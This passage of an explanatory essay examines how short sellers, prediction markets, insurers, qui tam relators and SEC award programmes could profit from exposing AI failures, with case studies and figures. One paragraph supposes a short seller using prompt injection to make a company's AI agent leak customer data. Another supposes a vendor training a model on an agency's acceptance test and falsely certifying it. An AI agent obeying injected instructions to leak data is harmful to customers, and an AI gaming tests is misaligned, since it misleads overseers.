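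An event study, the kind of comparison that Appel and Fos made for short campaigns, tries to separate such causes. In the version that Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe, the prediction reflects how the share usually moves with its industry as well as the market:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Suppose AMD usually moves 1.5 times as much as other chip shares, and those shares fell 4% on the day of the report. AMD's predicted fall would be 6%, leaving only 1.7 percentage points of its 7.7% fall attributable to Hunterbrook's allegations. A short seller profits from the whole fall, whatever caused it, but would lose money on the same report if the market rose strongly.

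### When AI claims moved a share price

The best-known share price fall after an AI error followed a trivial mistake. In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, its new chatbot, with an answer that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. On 8 February, after Reuters reported the error, Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% and the company lost about $100 billion in value. An astronomer who spotted the error and shorted $100,000 of the shares the evening before would have made nearly $8,000.

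The astronomer would have had little reason to expect the fall in Alphabet's shares, though. Investors seem to have worried less about the telescope error than about Google falling behind Microsoft, which had shown off a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before. Google's launch event on the 8th also disappointed them. Chatbots have made many similar errors since with no visible effect on share prices, and Alphabet's shares recovered within about three months.

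Short sellers have had more predictable success with AI washing at smaller companies. In February 2024 Wolfpack Research accused Innodata, an American data-services company, of exaggerating its AI. It alleged that a handful of employees had built the company's rudimentary AI platform and that most of the work was manual labour abroad. Innodata's shares fell by about 30% in a day. The company disputed the claims, and shareholders sued it. But technology companies then bought so much of Innodata's training data that its revenue nearly doubled in 2024, and the shares ended the year at more than double their price before the report. A short seller who closed the position soon after the report could have profited, but one who held it until the end of the year would have lost more than the position was originally worth.

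AppLovin, which sells software for placing adverts in phone apps, credited its rapid growth to an AI engine called AXON. In February 2025 two short sellers, Culper Research and Fuzzy Panda Research, published separate reports attacking the company. Culper argued that the AI story hid the true reasons for the growth, including apps that installed themselves on people's phones without proper consent. The shares fell 12% that day. AppLovin's chief executive said the reports were full of inaccuracies, and by September the shares were well above their price before the reports. In October Bloomberg reported that the SEC was investigating the company's data collection. The shares fell 14% in a day but stayed above that earlier price.

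Culper's complaint about the installations was partly that they harmed phone users. Investors cared because AppLovin would lose revenue if Apple or Google stopped the practice.

Short sellers targeting the largest AI companies have mostly focused on problems other than AI failures. Culper's May 2026 report on the chipmaker Nvidia concerned its chief executive's personal ties and foreshadowed a scandal that broke in November, according to CBS News' *Nvidia short-seller warned in May of CEO Jensen Huang's ties* (2026).

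### What event studies of AI failures find

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that share prices fell on average. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than older ones. The falls were largest after failures of accuracy, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This is discouraging for anyone who documents discrimination, since investors reacted least to failures of fairness.

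*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports much larger losses, with an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents at American financial companies. But the sample contained only five companies, so a single collapse could account for most of the average. Other financial companies lost 0.13% over three days.

A third study, *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023), found that investors mostly ignored news of fines under the EU's data protection law. It followed share prices for five trading days either side of 31 fines, which totalled €1.83 billion. The shares did worse than expected by a statistically significant amount in only three cases, and they did better than expected in 12. Larger fines had no clear effect.

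Those three falls ranged from about 9% to 13%, but there is some reason to doubt them. The largest was Amazon's, which the study dates to February 2022, although Amazon had disclosed the fine in July 2021. Many of the study's cases also had little to do with AI. British Airways, for example, was fined for a data breach. The study is therefore better evidence of investors' indifference to privacy fines than to AI failures.

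Investors seem to care about some AI risks that affect many companies at once. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that shares whose prices moved most closely with one group of AI news, largely about governance and regulation, earned roughly 0.5% a month more than those that moved with it least, after adjusting for other factors. The extra return may compensate investors for holding risky shares, and it does not help someone profit from evidence about one faulty model.

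### Why misleading investors costs more than harming users

A company's false claim about its AI inflates its share price because investors pay for the profits they expect the technology to bring. Harm to users lowers the price only by what investors expect it to cost the company in fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

A listed company might be worth $400 million because investors believe its software does work that people actually do by hand, and only $150 million without that belief. Exposing the truth should lower the share price by 62.5%, so a short position of $1 million would earn about $625,000.

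In a second example, a chatbot does $50,000 of harm to each of 10,000 users, or $500 million in all. If its developer is worth $2 trillion and investors expect it to pay for a tenth of the harm, the shares should fall by 0.0025%. The same short position would earn $25, even though the harm exposed is twice what the first company's investors stood to lose.

Company filings show a similar gap. US companies must tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of their incidents with the responsible companies' filings from before and after each incident. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as security holes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

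One of the researchers' examples is a change to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk before or after the change. This is indirect evidence about share prices, because they could not observe what each incident cost, and a company may fail to disclose an expensive risk.

Fines and lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to its users. Meta, the owner of Facebook, shut down its face recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Legislators who raise fines or make lawsuits easier therefore also raise what a short seller could earn by exposing such harm, though for companies as large as Meta, the increase in fines or damages would have to be enormous to make a difference.

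A company can also warn investors of the risk in advance. Jiang and others found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Tangermann reports. After a warning that broad, evidence of an ordinary fault may surprise investors less.

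### Prediction markets and insurance

Prediction markets let people bet on events without owning or borrowing shares. A contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 10 cents implies a chance of about 10%. Suppose a contract pays if a regulator orders a developer to withdraw its chatbot this year. A finder buys 50,000 contracts at 10 cents, for $5,000, and publishes the evidence. If the price rises to 40 cents, the finder can sell for $20,000, a profit of $15,000, even if the developer is private or worth trillions.

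An investor can bet on an AI failure in a prediction market only if a suitable contract already exists and someone is willing to take the other side. Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest such markets, have offered bets on which company will have the top-ranked AI model, but few people would think to offer one on an obscure harm that nobody has found yet. The market for such a contract is also so small that even a modest purchase can push up the price. The contract also needs an event that everyone can verify, such as a fine or a recall, and harm that breaks no rule may never lead to one. Employees cannot safely use these markets either. OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 for using confidential information to bet on them.

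Insurers have a more lasting reason to look for failures. A company that insures a developer against lawsuits will lose money if the model is worse than it appears, so it should be willing to pay for testing before it sets a price. American fire insurers did this in the 1890s, when they financed electrical testing at the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. The German insurer Munich Re has covered the performance of some AI models since 2018, but in 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

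An insurer would pay the finder for testing, probably a fixed fee whether or not the test found a failure. A stranger cannot insure a developer's chatbot and collect when it fails, because the law generally requires policyholders to have something of their own at stake. An insurer also has no reason to pay for evidence of harm its customer will never be liable for.

### Could the chance of profit cause a failure?

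Anyone who profits from a failure has a reason to let it continue, or to cause it. In 2016 a small security company, MedSec, found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. MedSec took its findings to the short-selling firm Muddy Waters rather than the manufacturer, in return for a share of the trading profits. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% on the day Muddy Waters published. St. Jude denied the allegations and sued, but in January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that hackers could exploit a transmitter used with the devices, and St. Jude issued a fix.

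The case shows that a short seller can profit from exposing a real technical flaw. The drawback was that patients learned their devices were vulnerable before any repair was available. Short sellers profit when the news surprises investors, and warning the manufacturer first would risk the news getting out early.

In April 2017 a man bombed the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a listed German football club, after buying options that would pay out if its shares fell. The attack injured two people. His trades helped the police find him, and a court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison.

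Sabotaging an AI system could be easier than bombing a bus. Someone with a short position might use prompt injection to make a company's AI agent leak customers' data, then publish the leak as if they had merely discovered it. This would probably not pay off against Alphabet, because one leak would hardly move its share price. A small company that depends on a single AI product is a better target, but honest short sellers also have the best chance of profiting from such companies.

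Sabotage and market manipulation are already crimes, and a large bet just before a failure is suspicious. The danger of sabotage would be greater in a prediction market that paid out on the harm itself, such as an AI system causing a certain number of deaths by December, because a saboteur would not need to fool investors. For much the same reason, US law lets regulators block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination or other unlawful acts.

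## How qui tam suits pay, and which AI failures they reach

A relator needs no capital to bring a qui tam suit and can sue a private company as easily as a listed one. The reward depends on what the government lost rather than on the company's share price. But the relator has to show that someone knowingly made a false claim for government money, and many AI failures involve no government money.

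### From sealed complaint to payment

Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool that turns doctors' notes into bills. The tool keeps adding a serious diagnosis that the patients do not have. The managers know this and leave it running, and the clinic overcharges Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, by $5,000 on each of 2,000 bills, or $10 million in total. A billing clerk notices and finds a lawyer, who will probably work for a share of any reward.

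The lawyer files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret even from the clinic. Only the government receives a copy, along with the clerk's evidence. The government then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join the case, as Judge Don Willett explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026), a federal appeals court decision. A judge can extend this deadline for good cause, and the extensions often add up to years. For suits about federally funded, state-run benefits, the Justice Department now aims to finish its review in 60 to 120 days, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Civil Division Accelerates Review of FCA Whistleblower Complaints* (2026).

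If the government joins, it takes charge of the case and the clerk has a secondary role. If it declines, the clerk can carry on alone, but the government can still end the suit later. That happened to Brook Jackson, the relator in the case before Willett. She had sued over the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine trials that her employer worked on. The government declined to join, then later asked for a dismissal, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026, almost six years after she sued.

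Most successful suits settle, often for about twice the government's loss. If the clerk's case goes to trial and the clinic loses, the court triples the $10 million. The statute gives the relator 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joins the suit and 25% to 30% if it declines.

| Outcome for $10 million of false billing | Recovery | Relator's share | Relator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government joins, clinic settles for double | $20 million | 15–25% | $3–5 million |
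| Government joins, clinic loses at trial | $30 million | 15–25% | $4.5–7.5 million |
| Government declines, clinic loses at trial | $30 million | 25–30% | $7.5–9 million |

A court also adds a penalty for each false claim, currently about $14,000 to $28,000. The minimum penalties on 2,000 bills would total about $28 million, nearly doubling the amounts in the last two rows, which gives a clinic a strong reason to settle.

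Carrying on without the government earns a larger share but is usually the worse bet. If the clerk has a 90% chance of a $20 million settlement with the government's help, a 20% share is worth $3.6 million on average. If the clerk has a 10% chance of winning $30 million alone, a 28% share is worth $840,000, and the clerk's lawyer has to pay for years of litigation. These chances are invented, but the government doesn't pursue most suits. In recent years it has pursued about 22% of them to a financial recovery, according to the Justice Department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026).

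### Who is allowed to sue

Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War because contractors were cheating the Union Army. In one case, an officer bought 1,000 mules at $119 each, but they were unfit for service, and some were blind or diseased. The original law gave the person who brought the suit, called the relator, half of the recovery, as Senator Chuck Grassley's *The False Claims Act Works* (2026) recounts.

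Such a large share also attracted people who had discovered nothing. By the 1940s some relators were filing suits copied from published criminal indictments. Congress responded in 1943 by cutting the reward and barring suits based on information the government already had, even if the relator had supplied it. After these changes, the law largely fell out of use. According to a 1981 report that Grassley cites, the Justice Department had taken civil action in only 28 of 393 fraud cases referred to it by other agencies. Grassley sponsored the 1986 reform, which set the present shares and made it easier to sue.

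Two rules still keep out latecomers. One is the first-to-file rule, under which only the government can bring another suit based on the same underlying facts while a qui tam suit is pending. Because the first complaint is sealed, a second employee may spend a year gathering evidence without knowing that a colleague has already filed. The rule encourages people to file early, sometimes before they have all the proof they need.

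The public-disclosure bar generally requires a court to dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, in a federal report, audit or investigation, or in a federal court case to which the government was a party. The suit can still proceed if the government opposes dismissal or if the relator qualifies as an "original source", for instance by having told the government before the information became public, or by having independent knowledge that materially adds to it.

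The public disclosure bar could easily block a suit by an AI researcher. Suppose an academic tests a fraud-detection model that a vendor has sold to a federal agency and finds it no better than guessing, although the vendor's bid claimed 95% accuracy. Academics normally publish such a result at once. But if a newspaper covers the paper and the academic sues afterwards, the vendor will ask the court to dismiss the suit as based on public information. Suing first is safer, but the seal then forbids the academic to reveal the suit, and most lawyers would advise against publicising the findings too. So unlike a short seller, who profits by publishing, the academic may have to keep quiet to be paid, perhaps for years, while the agency goes on using the model.

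### What the suits have paid

The $6.8 billion total for fiscal 2025 overstates what the government has collected, because it includes large judgments that the losing companies have appealed. According to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, by the whistleblower support group TAF Coalition, the two largest are $1.6 billion against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, and $290 million against the pharmacy benefits manager CVS Caremark.

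The relators pursued both those cases after the government declined to join. Declined cases brought in $2.29 billion on paper in 2025, almost twice the previous record, but only about $400 million without these two judgments. The relators in the two cases have received nothing so far. Partly for that reason, relators overall were awarded only about $330 million that year, or 6.2% of what qui tam suits officially recovered, well below the statutory minimum of 15%.

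Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, a third more than the year before. In the first seven months of fiscal 2026, through 30 April, the Justice Department received over 780 new suits, a pace of about 1,340 a year. It published its 2025 totals in January 2026, so the amount recovered in fiscal 2026 should appear within weeks.

Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the 2025 total, according to the Justice Department. The government pays for so much American medical care that a small change in how a hospital describes its patients can cost taxpayers a lot of money, so medical billing is the most promising place to look for an AI failure that would earn a relator a reward.

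### Do rewards bring insiders forward?

The best-known evidence comes from the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues. They began with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed against companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, because such suits are more likely to be frivolous. That left 216 alleged frauds. For each, they read about 800 news articles to work out who had first brought it to light. For example, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, rather than Sherron Watkins, with exposing Enron.

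Short sellers have good reasons to hide and were hard to identify, so the researchers credited them with exposing a fraud if the number of shares sold short had risen far above its usual level in the three months before the fraud emerged. In about 30% of cases the company itself revealed the problem, typically after a change of management or a financial crisis. The remaining cases were exposed as follows.

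| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 remaining cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

To test whether money mattered, they compared health care with other industries. Health care employees can often bring a qui tam suit, because so much of the industry's revenue comes from the government, while an employee of a retailer usually can't. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries.

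That large difference held up when the researchers allowed for other differences between industries. But they did not assign rewards at random, so some of the gap may reflect how easy the fraud was to notice. Health-care fraud often consists of false bills, which a nurse or clerk may see every day, whereas only a few people in a finance department may understand a scheme like Enron's.

The successful qui tam relators in this sample collected $46.7 million on average. The study of relators' careers described in the first section put the expected reward at about $140,000, but it included people whose suits brought in little or nothing, while Dyck and colleagues counted only relators who won cases about fraud at very large companies. Dyck and colleagues also found that 82% of employees who blew the whistle under their own names alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly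 changed their duties.

### When an AI failure is a false claim

A relator with evidence of an AI failure has to prove that someone made a false claim or statement, that the person knew it was false, that it mattered to the government's decision to pay, and that federal money was at stake. "Knew" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but a vendor that honestly overestimates its model is not liable.

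#### Software sold on false promises

Cases about ordinary software show how qui tam suits would work for AI. eClinicalWorks sold electronic medical records software to doctors, who could claim federal subsidies if their software had passed a certification test. The software was supposed to look up any drug by a standard code, but according to the Justice Department, the company typed in only the 16 codes that the test required. Brendan Delaney, a technician installing the software at New York's Rikers Island jail, noticed problems with it and sued. The company settled for $155 million in 2017, and Delaney received about $30 million.

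eClinicalWorks did not bill the government for those subsidies. The doctors did, in good faith, but the Act also covers anyone who *causes* a false claim. An AI vendor that trained its model on the answers to an agency's acceptance test, then certified that the model met the agency's standard, would be in much the same position.

A relator does not have to show that the flaw hurt anyone. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with insecure software while claiming to meet security standards. The government maintained that the claims were false whether or not hackers had exploited the weaknesses. A former Illumina manager received $1.9 million. By early 2026 the Justice Department had resolved 15 such cybersecurity cases, almost half of them against defence contractors, according to *FCA Developments*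 (2026). A relator could earn money in the same way by exposing a security hole in an AI agent if the vendor had promised a federal agency that there was no such hole.

The hardest element to prove may be that the falsehood mattered. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays despite knowing that a requirement has been broken, its payment is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. Every agency that buys a chatbot now knows that chatbots sometimes make things up. If the agency renews the contract after seeing errors, a relator will struggle to argue that knowing about them would have stopped it from paying. A specific lie, such as invented test results or a claim that people review every decision when nobody does, is a better basis for a suit.

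#### Software that inflates medical bills

Medicare pays private insurers more for sicker members, which gives insurers a reason to find as many diagnoses as possible. The Justice Department alleged that the health-care company Kaiser Permanente mined patients' past records for conditions it had not reported, then pressed doctors to add them to the files, sometimes months after the patient's visit. Ronda Osinek, a Kaiser employee, sued in 2013. The government joined in 2021, and in January 2026 Kaiser affiliates agreed to pay $556 million without admitting liability. Osinek and another whistleblower shared $95 million, about 17% of the settlement, more than twelve years after Osinek sued.

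Searching records for missed diagnoses is legal and often good medical practice. The alleged fraud was billing for conditions that the patients did not have or that had played no part in the visit. An AI tool can make these searches much cheaper, so an insurer could add unsupported diagnoses for far more patients without any doctor deciding to cheat.

Simple software can do this too. In November 2025 Vohra Wound Physicians, which treats patients in nursing homes, agreed to pay $24 million over allegations that it had programmed its records system to bill Medicare for surgery when its doctors had performed a cheaper procedure. The programming was evidence of intent. With a machine-learning model, nobody may have written an instruction to overcharge, so a relator would need to show, for example with emails warning managers, that they had seen the pattern and kept the model running. The Act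 also applies to those who knowingly keep money they owe the government, so a hospital that discovers it was overpaid because of an innocent error can violate the Act by not returning the money.

#### Harm to people the government does not pay for

Qui tam suits don't reach the chatbot from the first section, which encourages lonely users to cut themselves off from their families. The users pay for it themselves, so however much they suffer, the government has lost no money and there are no damages to triple.

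Suppose a federal agency buys the same chatbot for $2 million, and the developer falsely certifies that it has tested the chatbot for this kind of harm, as the contract requires. The government could now recover up to $6 million plus penalties, and a relator with a 20% share would get about $1.2 million. The reward would be the same whether the chatbot had harmed ten private users or a million, because damages are based on what the agency paid.

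Conduct that harms patients can lead to a recovery under the False Claims Act when the government pays for the treatment. Practice Fusion, another medical-records company, admitted taking payments from an opioid maker in return for on-screen alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe more opioids. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Federal health programmes had paid for some of the prescriptions, and American law forbids kickbacks in those programmes. If a consumer app had nudged people towards opioids bought with their own money, the Act would not have applied.

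State laws reach somewhat more cases, though they still concern money that someone obtained by deceiving a payer. Many states have their own false claims acts, and several took significant steps towards expanding theirs in 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). California and Illinois also let relators sue over fraud against private insurers, so a relator there could earn a reward for exposing an AI tool that inflated bills to a private insurer.

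### Suits found by running AI over public data

AI is already changing who becomes a relator. The Justice Department says that data miners, its term for people and companies that search public data for signs of fraud, have filed more than 45% of all qui tam suits since fiscal 2024. The government publishes what it pays many doctors, hospitals and borrowers. A data miner might look for a clinic that bills for more patients than it could see in a day, or a business that borrowed to pay 50 employees but lists a small flat as its address. Paul Perkins, who until recently helped oversee this work at the department, told Bloomberg that whistleblowers' use of AI and data analytics partly explained the rapid growth in suits (Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026)).

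Data miners have been especially interested in the government's pandemic loans to small businesses. About 840 settlements and judgments over pandemic relief total more than $850 million, or roughly $1 million each. A relator's 20% share of that would be $200,000. If a data miner spends $10,000 preparing a complaint, the suit is worth filing whenever the chance of success is above 5%. The engineer in the first section, who stood to lose $180,000 in costs and earnings, would need a 90% chance to justify suing for the same reward. Data miners have no job at the company to lose, so it makes sense for them to file many suits that an employee wouldn't risk.

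Critics object that data miners' suits flood the government with weak cases and expose innocent companies to investigation. More than three-quarters of the pandemic settlements and judgments came from cases the department had started itself, which it sees as a sign that data miners' suits succeed less often. Courts also require anyone alleging fraud to give specific details, and unusual numbers alone may not be enough. In *DOJ's FOCUS Initiative* (2026), lawyers at the firm Sidley point to frequent dismissals for this reason.

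In one example, Integra Med Analytics sued Baylor Scott & White Health, a Texas hospital group. Integra's analysis of Medicare claims showed that Baylor recorded certain serious complications far more often than other hospitals, and Integra inferred that Baylor was inventing them. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2020 because the figures were just as consistent with a lawful explanation. Medicare had encouraged hospitals to code complications more thoroughly, and Baylor might have been quicker to do it.

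The usual reply is that the government can sort good suits from bad before they do much damage. The seal keeps the accusation private in the meantime, and a data miner may spot a fraud that no insider would have reported. An early draft of the study by Dyck and colleagues also found that rewards helped expose fraud against the government without increasing frivolous suits. But that evidence dates from 1996 to 2004, when most relators were insiders. Employees are discouraged from bringing weak claims, as well as strong ones, by the fear of losing their careers, which data miners don't have.

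The Justice Department has tried to keep the good suits and discourage the rest. On 30 April 2026 it invited data miners to meet its fraud lawyers and explain why their methods reliably point to fraud, and it promised to give priority to those who had done careful work. It also sought to dismiss 25 suits in 2025, a notable increase, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Qui Tam News* (2026). Revised guidelines encourage its lawyers to revisit suits they had declined to join and seek their dismissal, and Perkins expects them to use this power more aggressively.

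Public data could help expose AI failures as well. If a hospital's bills for severe illness jump in the month after it installs new coding software, an outsider can see the jump, but not whether the patients were sicker or whether the managers knew the software was wrong. Someone inside the hospital would still have to supply that information, and would be taking the same risks as before.

### The constitutional challenge

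Since September 2024, relators have also had to worry that the courts might abolish qui tam suits. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, had sued her employer and several related companies in 2019 over alleged Medicare fraud. Goodwin's *Eleventh Circuit's Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open* (2026) recounts that the government declined to join and she carried on alone. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle threw out the case because nobody had appointed Zafirov to bring it. The judge reasoned that someone who prosecutes claims on behalf of the United States is a federal officer, and that the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint such officers.

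On 1 September 2026 a federal appeals court reversed that decision. The court said that an officer holds a continuing position, whereas a relator's role ends with the case, brings at most one payment and cannot pass to anyone else. But it left two other arguments for Mizelle to consider: that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that only the president can be responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. Every appeals court that has ruled on whether qui tam suits are constitutional has upheld them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

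The Supreme Court may find qui tam suits unconstitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2023 that there were "substantial arguments" against them, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the question in a suitable case. The appeal over the $1.6 billion Janssen judgment raises the same issue. As of October 2026 the appeal was in mediation, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). A settlement would leave the constitutional question for another case.

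Opponents of qui tam suits say that a private person with a financial interest should not decide when to enforce federal law. Defenders answer that the first Congress passed similar laws, so the people who wrote the Constitution evidently saw no conflict. They add that the government can take over or end any suit it dislikes, and the dismissal of Brook Jackson's case supports this point. But the more freely the government dismisses suits, the less reason anyone has to spend years preparing one. Grassley has complained to the Justice Department that its willingness to dismiss cases may discourage strong ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grassley Asks DOJ to Explain Unwanted False Claims Act Suits* (2026).

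If the challengers eventually win, the government could still sue over false claims itself, using whatever insiders chose to tell it. Relators could lose their pending suits, however good their evidence.

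## How US agencies pay for tips, and which AI failures qualify

The SEC brings every case itself, so its award programme does not depend on qui tam suits. The programme also covers wrongs that cost the government nothing, especially lies to investors, so it covers some AI failures that the False Claims Act does not.

### From tip to payment

Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In a hypothetical case, a data scientist at a listed insurer discovers that clerks do most of the work of the "AI engine" its executives praise to investors.

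The data scientist has to tell the SEC in writing before it inquires about the subject, because information provided only after an inquiry does not count as voluntary. Giving the story to a newspaper is not enough. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists failure to submit the information to the Commission among its reasons for refusing an award.

A tip can earn an award if it prompts a new investigation or adds significantly to an open one. Of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024, 27 had prompted an investigation or examination and 20 had contributed to an open one, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

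If the SEC wins or settles and the sanctions exceed $1 million, it posts a notice on its website, and the data scientist has 90 days to apply for an award. SEC lawyers ask the investigators what the tip contributed, then recommend a percentage to a staff committee, which issues a preliminary decision. The applicant can contest that decision, and any commissioner then has 30 days to ask for a further review. An applicant who receives no award can appeal to a federal court.

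If the applicant did nothing wrong and a 30% award would not exceed $5 million, the SEC starts from that maximum percentage. This covers cases that bring in up to about $16.7 million. If the insurer pays $12 million, the data scientist can expect $3.6 million. If it pays $100 million, the SEC chooses an award between $10 million and $30 million, depending largely on how significant the information was and how much the data scientist helped afterwards.

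The SEC pays less to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. It reduced eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025, up from three the year before. An employee who spends a year gathering stronger evidence therefore risks a smaller award.

The data scientist can stay anonymous only by having a lawyer submit the tip and deal with the SEC, and must give the SEC their name before being paid. With some exceptions, the law forbids the SEC from disclosing anything likely to identify a whistleblower. When the SEC publishes an award, it usually blacks out the case name and the percentage, so outsiders cannot reliably count how many awards, if any, have gone to people who reported AI failures.

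The SEC pays awards from its Investor Protection Fund, which held $318.5 million at the end of September 2025. Each award is a percentage of what the SEC collects, so a whistleblower can go unpaid even when the fund has money. In fiscal 2025, one whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing by the time it ruled on the award.

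Payment is slow. The SEC paid whistleblowers $171 million in fiscal 2025, including $110.3 million for awards made in earlier years, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). If the insurer's case takes three years and the award claim another two, the data scientist's $3.6 million is worth about $2.8 million on the day of the tip, discounted at 5% a year. The lawyer's fee, often around a third of the award, reduces this further.

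### What the SEC has paid

The SEC has awarded much less in recent years than in 2023. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) gives the figures for 2023, and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives those for 2026.

| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Total awarded | Individual awards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
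| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards dominate these totals. One whistleblower received $279 million in May 2023, the largest award listed in the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. That was nearly half of the year's total, and without it the average would have been about $4.8 million.

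The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower claims that it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, from October to December 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By 10 August it had awarded about $88 million, nearly 90% of it to three people. The mean award at that point was over $3 million, well above the previous year's, although Wang describes the average as a historic low. The typical award was indeed small, since 14 people received less than $500,000 each. The SEC then made more than half of the year's awards in the last seven weeks of the fiscal year, and these totalled about $70 million.

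Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" defeat the programme's purpose because senior executives will not risk their careers for them. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, is less critical, attributing the drop in 2025 partly to a new administration's priorities and to the SEC losing 17% of its staff while tips increased. The recovery in 2026 fits the second explanation somewhat better, though one year is limited evidence.

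The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two individuals sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent over 14,000 the year before. Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000. The SEC made roughly one award for every 310 of those 15,000 tips.

That ratio is a poor guide to anyone's chances, because the awards made in 2025 were for tips from earlier years. In fiscal 2025, the SEC granted awards to 48 of the people who applied for one and refused 275, so about 15% succeeded. This rate may understate the chances of someone with a good claim, since some applicants had nothing to do with the case they were claiming for.

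Future awards depend on the fines the SEC imposes now. The SEC (2026) reported that it filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained orders for $1.095 billion. Two years earlier, the orders came to $8.2 billion, more than half from one cryptocurrency case. If whistleblowers had contributed to every action in 2026 and the SEC collected every dollar, it could award them at most about $330 million. The real figure will be far lower, because many cases start without a tip.

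The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, runs a similar programme. It granted 15 awards totalling over $158 million (Fuson, 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*). The SEC's total for 2026 is close to this by coincidence. The CFTC also oversees American prediction markets, so it could in principle pay someone for reporting that a developer's employee had used confidential information to place bets.

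### Do the awards deter or uncover fraud?

The programme's effect is hard to measure because it began for all American listed companies at once. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found a way round this in a 2022 study. Before 2010, some states already had false claims acts that could reward people for exposing fraud that cost the state money, including losses in its pension funds. Companies in which those funds had invested therefore already faced the possibility of paid whistleblowers, so the federal programme changed less for them than for others.

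Berger and Lee compared the two groups before and after the Dodd-Frank Act and estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to the rest. That is a large effect for a programme that mostly moves money from wrongdoers to informants. The comparison assumes that nothing else in those years affected the two groups differently. This is a strong assumption, because the period included the aftermath of a financial crisis and many other new rules.

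Andrew Call and colleagues matched employees' whistleblower complaints, obtained from the government, with federal enforcement actions for false financial reporting. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies paid larger penalties and executives went to prison for longer. In an early version of the study, the differences were around $90 million in penalties for the company and about two extra years in prison for executives.

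Whistleblowers may come forward more often when the fraud is worse, so they may not have caused the whole difference. Most of the cases also predate the SEC's awards. The study is good evidence that insiders' information helps investigators, but not that paying for information produces more of it. The comparison between health care and other industries by Dyck and colleagues, in the previous section, is more direct evidence about the effect of payment.

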